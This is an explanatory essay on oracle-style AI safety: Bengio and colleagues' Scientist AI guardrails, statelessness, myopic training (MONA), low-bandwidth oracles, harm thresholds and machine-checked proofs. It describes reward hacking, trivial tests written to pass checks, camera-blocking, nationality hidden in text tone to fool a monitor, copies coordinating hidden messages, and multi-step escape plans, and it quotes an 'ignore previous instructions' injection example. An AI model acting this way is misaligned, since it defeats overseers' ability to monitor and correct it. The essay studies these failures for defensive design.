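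Heitzig's formula also shows how each answer would affect the founder:

| What the founder hears | Her chance of success |
|---|---|
| No answer | 40% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 90% |
| The minimal answer, or 0.10 to 0.40 | 22% |
| The even-handed answer, 0.10 to 0.90 | 41% |

The even-handed answer does little damage but gives the founder almost no information. The minimal answer is more precise, but hearing it nearly halves her chance of success. Heitzig's stated aim is to remove the oracle's choice, not its influence, and the method does that. The founder might still reasonably prefer a rule that gave some weight to her interests.

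People still have to choose between the minimal and the even-handed answer, which Heitzig calls a real modelling decision. The minimal answer depends heavily on the baseline. If the startup's chance without an answer were just above 0.8, the values would rise to 0.9 instead, so a small error in estimating the baseline could turn a pessimistic report into an optimistic one.

Reporting sets also makes it harder to estimate how people would react to answers that the oracle never publishes. With 100 possible probabilities, there are about 10³⁰ possible sets, of which only 5,050 are intervals. But under the conditions of Heitzig's proof, the oracle needs only the baseline and people's reactions to single numbers.

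Heitzig proposes the method as a rule for the Scaffold in the Scientist AI. The Predictor would estimate the reactions, and a separate search would find the set of answers. The rule would be easy to audit because it involves no judgement about harm. However, the current Scaffold releases a single answer, so it would have to change to report a set.

### Matching the method to the question

If people's reactions don't affect the outcome, all three methods give the same number. Heitzig proves this for the set, which shrinks to the ordinary probability. Operators can check whether reactions matter by asking the Predictor what would happen under several published answers. If the results barely differ, operators don't need to choose between the methods.

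The unread answer suits someone deciding whether to publish or act, such as the regulator considering a warning. It is also the easiest of the three to learn from old records, because those records describe events that the oracle's forecasts did not influence. For a new kind of question, where nobody knows how people would react to a forecast, the unread answer may be the only one with much data to support it.

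A self-consistent number suits readers who need to plan around what will happen, such as drivers choosing a route. If only one such number exists, the Scaffold has no choice to make. If there are several, an audited rule for choosing among them works well when nearly everyone agrees which outcome is worse, as with a bank run. The rule should also avoid unstable solutions such as the newspaper's 0.6, since a slightly stronger reaction than expected would push the outcome away from the forecast.

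A set of answers suits questions where people disagree about which outcome is better, such as elections and share prices, and where readers can use a range. For example, an investor can work with a profit between 6 and 10.5. A range from 0.10 to 0.90 is not very useful as a forecast, but operators can take it as a warning that any single number they publish could decide the outcome, which may be a good reason not to publish one.

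## Keeping no memory between questions

A plan spread over many answers could do harm that no single answer does. One safeguard is to build the oracle so that it retains nothing between questions. Bengio and colleagues include this requirement in their formal definition of the Predictor. A Predictor is stateless if its output depends only on the current query (x, y), where x is the context and y is the statement to judge. In particular, it has no writable memory that persists between queries.

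In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues describe the same idea as a "fresh instance" for every query. A network that reads a long input piece by piece may keep a running summary, but it has to reset that summary before the next query. Two identical queries should then give the same result.

Even random sampling can break this rule. The Predictor may average over several randomly chosen explanations. A random number generator normally changes its stored state each time a program uses it, so that state is a small record of earlier use. A builder can avoid this by restarting the generator from the same value for every query.

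Statelessness also helps with testing. An auditor can replay an old query or try a hundred variations of it, and the oracle cannot use earlier questions to detect that it is being tested.

### Where a record can survive

Ordinary language models already come close to this definition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a model as a function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. Using the model does not change its parameters, so if an earlier answer matters, the next prompt has to include it. To play tic-tac-toe with the model, for example, a user has to describe the board with every move.

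Chat assistants nevertheless seem to remember their users. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) explains this with three layers of memory. The weights hold a compressed, frozen version of the training data. The prompt holds the conversation so far and any documents the product has retrieved. Outside the model, the product keeps logs, user profiles and files, and inserts parts of them into later prompts. According to the paper, people who call these models stateless mean only that the weights stay fixed during use.

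The builder of a stateless oracle has to consider every place where a record could survive, including some that the formal definition allows:

| Possible record | Does the definition forbid it? | What the builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation history in the prompt | No, it is part of the current query | Start each query with an empty history |
| Cached intermediate results | Yes, if they can change a later answer | Clear them, or reuse them only for identical text |
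| Logs and user profiles | Not if the Predictor cannot read them | Keep them out of its prompts |
| Weight updates from use | Yes | Freeze the weights |
| Old answers that users paste into new questions | No | Label or remove them where possible |
| Old answers in the next training set | No, they train a new Predictor | Record them as dated claims |

Caches need the most care. According to *Memory for Large Language Models* (2026), a model's internal activity acts as a short-lived memory, which the system typically discards after answering. *MemOS* (2025) counts the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for text the model has already read, as short-term memory because it keeps influencing what the model writes. A service can save time by keeping this cache for a later prompt that begins with the same text. Reusing the cache should affect only speed, but a faulty cache could carry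 one user's text into another user's answer.

Bengio and colleagues let developers add the observed effects of published answers to the next training set, which makes that set a slower kind of memory. Each Predictor keeps no record of its own queries, but its successor can learn what the earlier Predictor published and what happened next.

*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a check for a hidden record. Suppose a model's output states that it has privately picked a number from 1 to 10. If the model holds one number, its probabilities of answering "yes" to "Is it 1?", "Is it 2?" and so on must add up to 1. The paper reports that language models fail to maintain hidden values like this. That failure would be welcome in an oracle, because any information passed between queries would have to be in the text, where people can look for it. They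 might still miss it, as the experiment with loan applications described below shows.

### Does pursuing a goal require memory?

The 2025 proposal gives a more ambitious reason for removing memory, which is that an agent cannot pursue a goal without it. Bengio and colleagues argue as follows:

1. A goal is an arbitrary choice, because the system could have had the opposite one.
2. To pursue the goal, the system has to stick to that choice over time.
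3. It therefore needs a persistent state to keep track of the choice.

An agent's state typically also includes information about itself and its situation, which it updates as it makes new observations. The authors expect a system without such a state to have no lasting goals of its own and little awareness of its place in the world.

A chess program shows where this argument falls short. Suppose the program receives only the current position, returns a move, and then restarts with no record of the game. It has a pawn three squares from the far end, where the pawn can become a queen. The program advances the pawn. On its next turn, it receives a position with the pawn two squares from the end and advances it again, and one turn later it has a queen. It has carried out a three-move plan without remembering any of it, because the board records the plan's progress and the program's fixed code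 or weights contain the preference for winning.

The 2025 proposal classifies chess programs as goal-directed. Its argument therefore holds only if "persistent state" includes fixed weights, which a stateless Predictor also has. Removing writable memory does not remove a goal from the weights, and only training can prevent one from forming there.

An oracle's equivalent of the board is whatever the query reveals about the world. In the earlier example of the company network, the oracle recommends a spare account on Monday and a looser traffic rule on Wednesday. If the administrator pastes the current network settings into Wednesday's question, the spare account appears in them, and the oracle can infer that the first step is complete. This requires very little information. Two bits can distinguish the four stages of a three-step plan and ten bits can distinguish 1,024, while a list of network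 settings contains thousands of bits.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent could rebuild its state from the question. They suggest leaving any reference to the AI out of the question or, if that isn't possible, adding the premise that the AI is disconnected from the world. Neither step would remove the spare account from the list of settings.

Statelessness makes some deceptive strategies harder. The oracle has to treat identical queries alike, so it can't behave well for the first hundred queries and then change. It also keeps no record of its lies. Suppose it gives a regulator a false figure for a bank's reserves, and a journalist asks about the bank a week later. The oracle could stay consistent only by following a fixed rule that produces the same lie whenever someone asks that kind of question, and auditors could trigger that rule too.

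Statelessness has a smaller role in the 2026 safety argument. Bengio and colleagues call it "a further mitigation" against strategies that need a persistent state across queries, and mention it only after the ban on rewarding an answer's effects. They do not use it in the proof of their safety bound. The chess example supports this more modest claim.

### Rating a move and playing it

A critic of the 2025 proposal also used chess to question its distinction between a goal-directed chess player and an ordinary classifier. If a developer trains a program to classify chess moves by quality, anyone can turn it into a chess player by always playing the highest-rated move. The critic concluded that the only difference is whether people call the output a classification or a move.

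Another participant replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to bring about particular outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle's answers should instead meet a standard, such as truth, that doesn't depend on what people do with them.

A change in the rules can distinguish a program that only measures the quality of moves from one that is rewarded for winning. Suppose the operators start playing the lowest-rated move. The first program gives the same ratings as before, and its side loses. The second, if it continues to train under the new rule, learns to give good moves low ratings. Neither program needs any memory of earlier moves.

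The reply covers the classifier, but not everything people might build with it. A classifier combined with a rule for playing the move it rates highest is a chess player, just as a program that calls an oracle in a loop can be an agent.

### Memory, reward and indifference to the future

Three properties are easy to confuse: having no memory of earlier questions, receiving a reward only for the current answer, and being indifferent to the future. Memory determines what information reaches the system. The reward determines which behaviour training favours. A trained system is indifferent to the future if its answers do not depend on which later events they would cause.

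Armstrong and O'Rourke's work shows why the reward matters separately from memory. They describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a short list of answers that its operators consider safe, and they insist that its reward be episodic, like the counterfactual oracle's. If the reward were spread over many questions, the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but together lead to its release. Erasing its memory between questions would not remove this incentive, because each query might still reveal enough for the oracle to choose the next answer in the series.

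They add that if one long answer is split among several oracles, the operators have to check one oracle's part, reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the next. If the operators can check only the complete answer, each oracle stands to gain by supplying its part of a dangerous message, because release would bring all of them a higher reward.

An agent can also have a short-sighted reward and a complete memory. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The episode ends when the operator leaves the room, and no information can get out before then. By the time the agent's words can affect the outside world, it has already received all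 its rewards for the episode. Because it maximises only those rewards, it gains nothing from power outside the room.

This agent remembers every action, observation and reward from earlier episodes and uses them to update its beliefs. It starts each new episode by choosing the most probable model of the world. Sometimes it lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode, more often when it expects to learn more from doing so. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's episodes become rare and that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The agent is capable because it remembers earlier episodes, and it is indifferent to the outside world because of when its rewards arrive.

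Nobody can run this design, because the agent would have to simulate the whole world under an enormous number of theories. The agent is indifferent to outside power only in the limit, after it has learned enough. Its reward also comes from the person in the room, so it could still gain by flattering or misleading that person.

### Experiments with short-sighted training

Experiments on working systems show what a short-sighted reward can and can't do. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to maximise its current reward plus the rewards it expects later. MONA, the method they propose, instead trains each action to maximise

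r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance. This setup provably removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards, though the agent still has an incentive to influence the overseer's approval.

One experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to review invented loan applications in two steps. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A second model penalised any mention of nationality.

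Both training methods kept this penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, in five runs each. But the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, those agents' performance fell sharply, while the MONA agents' performance stayed about the same.

The ordinary agents had hidden the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. The summary for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 described these figures as a "very low debt-to-income ratio". The summary for an English applicant with the same figures included a warning that they left very little disposable income. The agent could not see the original application when making its decision, so it had learned to use the summary as a memory. A stateless oracle could pass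 information to its later queries in the same way if users pasted its answers into new questions.

Penalties for mentioning nationality do not seem to have caused the agent to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

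In another experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which poor code could pass. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned a lower average reward in training but wrote better code, as measured by separate, more thorough tests.

A third experiment used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 points per step. The episode was supposed to end when the camera detected a box going in, but an agent that blocked the camera could push in both boxes. The second box made up for the points lost over 100 steps, so an agent that planned far enough ahead could gain by blocking the camera. The MONA agent did not learn to do this, while agents trained to look further ahead did.

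Short-sighted training stopped working when the approval depended on results. In the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the overseer's estimate with the score that a frozen copy of the decision maker earned after reading the summary. The agent still got its reward only for the current step, but it went back to hiding nationality in the summary's tone. An oracle rewarded separately for each answer could likewise learn to manipulate its readers if the reward depends on what they do next, so the ban on rewarding an answer's effects is also needed.

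These tests were small, and most current systems act over many more than two steps. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that their method removes an incentive but doesn't guarantee that the trained agent will ignore the future. Language models, for example, learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. A model might also pursue aims that come from a "character" its developers gave it. The method also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that just contains the expected test results.

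| System | Remembers the past? | Does its reward depend on later events? | Indifferent to the future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless chess program | No | Yes, on the result of the game | No |
| Boxed agent of Cohen and colleagues | Yes, everything | Only within the episode | Towards the outside world, in the limit |
| MONA agent | Only through text it passes on | No, if approval ignores results | Not guaranteed |
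| Scientist AI's Predictor | No | No | Intended, but not yet shown |

### Copies that agree without communicating

A company may run thousands of copies of an oracle at once. If the copies are stateless and compute the same function, they give the same answer to the same question without communicating, just as two calculators both give 391 for 17 × 23.

Copies can also divide a task. Suppose operators ask one copy for the first 5 bits of an answer and another for the last 5. If each copy chose its bits at random, the chance of producing a particular dangerous message would be 1 in 1,024. But both copies run the same function, which can respond to "first half" with the first 5 bits of that message and to "second half" with the rest. The copies would then produce the whole message every time, although neither had seen the other's answer. Training would have to produce this behavior, by accident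 or through a bad reward, but once it is in the weights, removing memory does not prevent the coordination.

Removing memory can make copies of the AI more alike, because copies that remembered their own users would gradually diverge. This makes the copies easier to audit, since a fault in one is present in all of them, but it also means the fault affects every user who asks a question that triggers it.

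### What forgetting costs

An oracle without memory is less convenient, because users have to supply the context again each time. Suppose an engineer traces a fault over 20 exchanges, each of which adds 1,000 words to the conversation. If every prompt repeats the whole conversation, the oracle reads

1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 words

An oracle that remembered the conversation would read only 20,000. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* describes a similar problem for a stateless agent, whose work on a task grows with the number of steps. A cache could avoid much of the repeated reading, but the builder would have to control what the cache kept.

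Resending the conversation also gives the oracle back the information that statelessness was meant to withhold. One compromise is to keep the history during a single task and delete it when the task ends. The oracle could then use the history to carry out a plan only within that task, though it might still learn from the outside world how the plan is progressing.

The oracle also cannot learn from corrections until its next training run. If a user points out a mistake on Monday, the oracle may repeat it on Tuesday.

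### A Guardrail that has to remember

The Guardrail may need the history that the oracle is not supposed to keep. A Guardrail that checks only one of the suggestions in the network example may find nothing wrong with it, but one that checks the whole series has a better chance of detecting the escape plan. It could also track small risks that add up over many answers.

Bengio and colleagues note that the context the Scaffold gives the Guardrail can include a history of past queries. The Predictor still meets the definition of statelessness, because the Scaffold stores the history and supplies it as part of the current query. The Scaffold can also leave the history out of requests for an answer and include it only in requests for an estimate of harm. The history can then affect whether an answer is released or blocked, but not the answer's content.

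This separation is imperfect because the Guardrail is also a Predictor and may have the same weights as the one that produced the answer. If those weights contained a hidden goal, the Guardrail could use the log to see how far a plan had progressed, then release the next step and block answers that interfered with the plan. Each decision to release or block carries at most one bit, but these could add up to a thousand bits over a thousand queries. A separately trained Guardrail would reduce this risk if it did not learn the same goal.

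The log also creates a privacy problem. *Six misconceptions about large language models* notes that many of the privacy and governance risks of chat assistants lie in the records that products keep outside the model. To reveal a plan spread over six months, the log must hold six months of people's questions, and if the plan involves several users, the Guardrail has to compare their questions with one another. Deleting entries after 30 days would protect users better, but the Guardrail could no longer connect steps more than 30 days apart. Keeping the log outside the Predictor at least lets people inspect it, restrict who can read it and decide when to delete it.

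## Checking an answer before it is released

The easiest check happens before the oracle answers anything, when its operators decide which answers it can give. Later checks examine the reasoning behind an answer and estimate what would happen if people read it.

### A list of allowed answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that its operators consider safe. At the extreme, the list contains just "yes" and "no". To allow more varied answers, the operators can estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and permit only shorter ones. The design still assumes that some output would get the oracle released, but the oracle can't send that output because it isn't on the list.

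People read every answer, and every answer can earn a reward, which depends on what happens before the episode ends. Suppose the operators want to know which company's shares will do best next week. L is then a list of companies, and the reward for naming company o is

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

Here |L| is the number of companies and r(o) is the chosen company's rank at the end of the week. With 32 companies, naming the best performer earns 1, the third-best 0.94 and the worst 0.

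Some answers are hard to score even afterwards. If the oracle recommends a research project and the operators fund it, they can't tell whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project drawn at random from the list and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. The operators can judge this entirely subjectively. But the oracle then earns its reward by pleasing its judges through the effects of a released answer, and the Scientist AI's training rules forbid this. The method's safety depends on the list being short and the reward covering only one question. Forecasts can still be self-fulfilling even if the list looks harmless.

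Two 5-bit answers that are each safe can be dangerous in combination. Suppose a hospital asks one oracle to choose among 32 instructions, such as "halve" and "double", and another to choose among 32 drugs. Staff review all 64 entries and find nothing dangerous, because neither "double" nor "morphine" harms anyone by itself, but the combined answer "double morphine" might kill a patient.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's rule of settling one oracle's part before starting the next works only if people can judge each part separately. Here they can't, because nobody can tell whether "double" is right without knowing the drug. The staff could review all 1,024 pairs instead, but adding a third oracle that chooses among 32 times of day would give them 32,768 combinations to review.

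The Scientist AI's Predictor also has a narrow output, a probability with a fixed number of binary digits. With 8 digits, it can give at most 256 different answers. But Bengio and colleagues let the system also return the statements that support its answer, and a page of text can carry thousands of bits. An explanation makes the answer easier to check but also gives the system much more room to influence the person checking.

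### Rating each step of the reasoning

The Predictor can answer a question directly, in one pass through its network, or with help from the Explainer, the component that proposes unobserved facts. The slower route works as follows:

1. The Explainer proposes a few statements that bear on the question, and may also propose how they depend on one another.
2. The Predictor gives each statement a probability.
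3. The system draws truth values for the statements at random, using those probabilities, and the Predictor estimates the answer for each draw.
4. The system averages the estimates, often over several sets of statements.

Suppose an engineer asks how likely it is that a bridge will have to close this year, and the Predictor's direct answer is 5%. The Explainer proposes the statement "the crack in the north girder is growing". The Predictor gives this a probability of 40%, and puts the chance of closure at 50% if the crack is growing and 5% if it isn't. The average is

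0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23

The answers of 5% and 23% contradict each other. The training objective penalises such contradictions because its target, the Bayesian posterior, contains none. Bengio and colleagues conclude that a chain of reasoning that is plausible at every step but reaches a harmful conclusion would raise the training loss. The system calculates its answer from the probabilities of the statements, whereas an ordinary chatbot's stated reasons may have had no part in producing its answer.

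A false answer can still be coherent. If the Predictor wrongly gave the growing crack a probability of 5%, the average would be about 7%, and nothing in the reasoning would look wrong. But the same statement also has to account for strain readings, inspection reports and rust stains, so the mistake should cause errors in those answers too. The Explainer might also fail to propose the crack, leaving a coherent argument that omits the most important fact. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not an independent source of truth. Drawing several sets of statements makes an omission less likely, and an auditor who suspects one can ask the Predictor about the crack directly.

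The penalty applies during training, so it doesn't stop a bad answer after deployment. Ordinary code in the Scaffold could repeat the comparison before each answer is released and hold back any answer whose direct and explained versions differ widely.

### Knowledge that never reaches words

A network may also compute information that its answers leave out. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the problem of "eliciting latent knowledge", which is how to make a model's answers reflect this internal information. The bridge example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a developer trains a network to predict inspectors' reports from photographs. One version might report whether there is a crack, and another what an inspector would conclude. Both fit the data when the inspectors are right, but the second fits better when they miss a crack.

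The Scientist AI's partial remedy is to phrase questions factually, so that an operator can ask whether the crack is growing instead of what an inspector would write. Bengio and colleagues concede that this works only for knowledge the model can put into words. Their formal test of caution also misses knowledge the model can't put into words, because it counts only overconfident answers, such as one above 95% when the ideal posterior is below 90%. A Predictor that answered "50%" while its hidden layers encoded the solution would pass.

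The remaining danger, in their view, is an optimiser hidden in the weights that gives coherent explanations while distorting the answers safety depends on. They argue that its plans would either appear among the Explainer's statements, where auditors could find them, or require a sustained pattern of wrong harm estimates. Such a pattern should raise the loss, and Predictors that produce it count as rare under their safety bound, so this second part of the argument depends on the strength of that bound.

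### Judging the release, not the answer

A correct and well-reasoned answer can still be dangerous to publish. The Scaffold therefore calls a Predictor again as a Guardrail to estimate the harm from releasing the answer. The Scaffold may already have used harm estimates to choose among self-consistent forecasts, but now it can only release the chosen forecast unchanged or return "no prediction". If it could lower a forecast from 30% to 20% to make it less alarming, readers could no longer trust the published figure as a probability.

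Let H be a harmful event, c the context of the question and q the proposed answer. With logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the rise in the log-odds of harm is

Δ = logit Q(H | c, do(answer = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(no answer))

A negative Δ counts as zero. The Guardrail withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.001 if the system stays silent and 0.002 if it answers. The log-odds rise from −6.91 to −6.21, so Δ is about 0.69, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks the answer. Other cases give less obvious results:

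| Harm if withheld | Harm if released | Δ | Decision at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 | Withhold |
| One in a billion | Two in a billion | 0.69 | Withhold |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.44 | Release |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | Release |

For rare harms, the rule in effect limits the factor by which an answer may multiply the risk. It therefore blocks an answer that adds one chance in a billion but releases one that adds ten percentage points. Bengio and colleagues replace probabilities very close to 0 or 1 with a fixed minimum or maximum to keep the log-odds finite. A minimum of one in a million would remove the rise in the second row. The designers would need a lower threshold or a separate limit on the absolute increase to block the answer in the third row.

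The threshold also has to allow for errors in the estimates. If each of the two log-odds can be wrong by 0.1, Δ can be wrong by 0.2. Designers who want to block every true rise of 0.5 should then set α to 0.3.

Small increases in risk can accumulate. If 100 answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the effects added up, the probability of harm would go from 0.001 to about 0.96 without the Guardrail blocking anything. Giving the Guardrail the history of earlier answers doesn't solve this by itself, because the risk from those answers would be present whether or not the system released the next one, so it would largely cancel out of Δ. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a separate assumption that the whole deployment stays within a total limit.

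They suggest dividing that limit among the answers or keeping a running risk budget. If a total of 0.5 in log-odds were spread evenly over 100 answers, each could raise the probability of harm from 0.001 to only 0.001005. A Predictor whose log-odds can be wrong by 0.1 could not reliably detect such a small change, so the operators would have to release fewer answers or accept more risk.

### Who defines harm, and when silence causes it

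People have to decide what counts as H, and the designers can write the definition in ordinary language. One example in the 2026 argument is a single actor holding more economic, computing or political resources than a set limit. Bengio and colleagues call the choice a very difficult normative question and do not try to settle it. They argue that the definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the Guardrail and the safety analysis. A definition that had to withstand a powerful optimiser would be much harder to write, and they think writing one would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

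Ambiguity in the definition should make the Guardrail more cautious. Suppose H is "serious harm to the public", and there is a 20% chance that this phrase covers a large loss of private data. On that reading, releasing an answer carries a 5% risk of harm, while on the narrower reading the risk is 0.1%. The weighted average risk is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.0108. If the risk from staying silent is 0.001 on both readings, Δ is about 2.4, and the Guardrail withholds the answer even though the narrower reading is more likely.

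The Guardrail will enforce a bad definition of harm as strictly as a good one. A government could define harm as public protest, and the same code would withhold any answer likely to cause a protest. Auditors could see the definition, but only the people with authority over the system could change it.

The definition of H also determines whether withholding an answer appears safe. Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine is dangerous for a small child who has just swallowed some. If H covers only deliberate poisoning, releasing the answer might raise the probability of H from 0.0001 to 0.0002, so the Guardrail would withhold it. If H covers any death by poisoning, the probability might be 0.02 without the answer and 0.005 with it, so the Guardrail would release it.

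Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their rule assumes withholding an answer is the conservative option. They say the threshold needs separate analysis where abstaining carries its own risk. A broader definition of harm helps, but it also requires designers to weigh different harms against each other, because H records only whether harm occurred, not how bad it was.

Withholding an answer can also reveal information. If a Guardrail regularly withholds forecasts that might start a bank run, depositors may learn to treat "no prediction" as a warning. The Predictor can estimate how they would react to a single withheld forecast. But the rule applies to each question separately and holds the treatment of all the others fixed, so it doesn't account for how regularly withholding forecasts changes what people infer when one is missing.

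### Listening to the most worrying plausible theory

The Guardrail's estimate averages over theories of the world, so it can hide a correct minority view. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. If the members vote, the majority may overrule that member. Accepting the most alarming estimate would never understate the danger, but one badly mistaken member could then block every answer.

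Their compromise is to rank the theories by posterior probability and keep only the plausible ones. A theory stays if its posterior is at least κ times the combined posterior of itself and all those ranked above it. The Guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm among the theories that remain. Suppose there are four:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.001 |
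| B | 0.30 | 0.002 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.9 |

The average probability of harm is about 3.5%. With κ = 0.05, theory D drops out because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1, and the cautious estimate is theory C's 20%. With κ = 0.01, theory D stays in and the cautious estimate rises to 90%.

The method comes with a guarantee. If κ is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the cautious estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, however long the system runs. The proof has three steps:

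1. As data arrive, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ.
2. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior thus stays at or above δ times its prior, which is more than κ.
3. A theory with a posterior above κ always stays on the list, because the combined posterior it has to match can't exceed 1. The highest estimate on the list is then at least as high as the true theory's.

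The guarantee can require a very small κ. If each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, a true theory that takes 100 bits to describe has a prior of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. For 99% confidence, κ would have to be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. Almost any theory that fits the data would then stay on the list, including theories in which a harmless answer leads to disaster.

Bengio and colleagues prove that when observations are independent draws from a fixed process, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability eventually gives an estimate of harm probability at least as high as the true value. But the proof doesn't show how much data this takes, and real observations are rarely independent.

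Both methods were tested in a game with ten slot-machine arms. Each arm had ten features that could be on or off, and a hidden pattern determined which features paid, so there were 1,024 possible theories about the pattern. A payout above a threshold made the machine explode, so the most profitable arms were also the most dangerous. An agent made up to 25 pulls, and a Guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of explosion exceeded a limit.

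The Guardrail rarely blocked anything when κ was close to 1, and explosions were frequent; when κ was close to 0, it blocked almost everything, so the agent was safe but earned little. At values in between, it performed about as well as a Guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse, so the cautious method showed no clear advantage in this game. Across all arms, the method overestimated risk more often than the theory required, but for arms with a true 50% chance of exploding, large values of κ usually led to underestimates.

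Even a Guardrail with access to the true theory allowed many explosions when the risk limit was 10% per pull. If every pull carried a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion within 25 pulls would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

Another difficulty resembles the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. A system learns about harm from records, and the theories "harm occurred" and "somebody recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the recording works. If an agent disables the recorder, the new data fit the second theory better. Bengio and colleagues show that a small enough κ will very probably keep both theories on the list until the first failure. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the Guardrail could block the first attempt.

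The 2026 Guardrail returns to the average risk across theories, but compares it with the average risk if the system stays silent. A network can estimate an average without searching for the most worrying theory, a search the 2024 paper had listed as an open problem. However, the later safety argument covers only the risk the posterior predicts, which can differ from the true risk. If theory D is true, for example, the average is 3.5% when the true risk is 90%.

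The later design also offers approaches to two other open problems by describing harm in ordinary language and using the Explainer's partial explanations instead of complete theories. It makes less progress on the 2024 paper's question of how to stop an agent from finding loopholes in the risk estimator. The design records untrusted text as someone's words, so it treats "ignore previous instructions" as a fact about what someone wrote, not as a command. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection, but their safety argument does not cover deliberate attacks. For future work, they suggest estimating the Guardrail's own error separately and making the threshold stricter when that error is likely to be large.

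### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, people can verify an answer without trusting its author or a probability estimate. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Because this takes so many steps, a computer usually does the checking. Lean is a programming language for such proofs.

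On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. It ran to 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, on four grounds:

1. The statement of the hypothesis was right. It came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, and experts had vetted it.
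2. The code compiled. Dozens of people ran it and got the same exported proof file.
3. The code proved that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with the version in Mathlib.
4. The proof was valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported file.

The exported file was inert data, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with the checkers. Automated checking also avoids the low-bandwidth oracle's problem with long messages, because an oracle can send millions of lines to a checking program while people receive a single bit, valid or invalid. People lose that protection if they then read the proof for its ideas, as mathematicians naturally want to.

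People still have to trust the statement and the checkers. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, though no valid proof of it can exist.

A valid proof may also prove something other than the intended claim. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code, but in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed so.

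The checkers can have faults too. Lean relies on a small trusted program, its kernel, to check every proof. Breitner recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found several in the kernel and in other checkers. Some worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing a real proof, although Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless someone had asked it to. He responded by writing con-leche, a checker with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. It was one of two such checkers that the Lean and Mathlib communities used on the Riemann proof. Their guarantee assumes that standard set theory is sound.

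Answers to most questions people would ask an oracle can't be checked in a similar way, because no set of axioms implies that a particular bank will fail. Someone could prove a theorem about a mathematical model of the bank, but the proof would not show that the model matches the bank. Precise definitions are difficult even within mathematics. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post reports that, as of November 2026, its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of them. A definition of "serious harm to the public" would be much harder to write and to check.

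Some other answers are also easier to check than to find. For example, multiplying 17 by 23 confirms that they are factors of 391. But a correct answer can still be harmful. The factors of a much larger number might let someone decrypt a bank's messages, so even an answer that has been proved correct has to pass the Guardrail.

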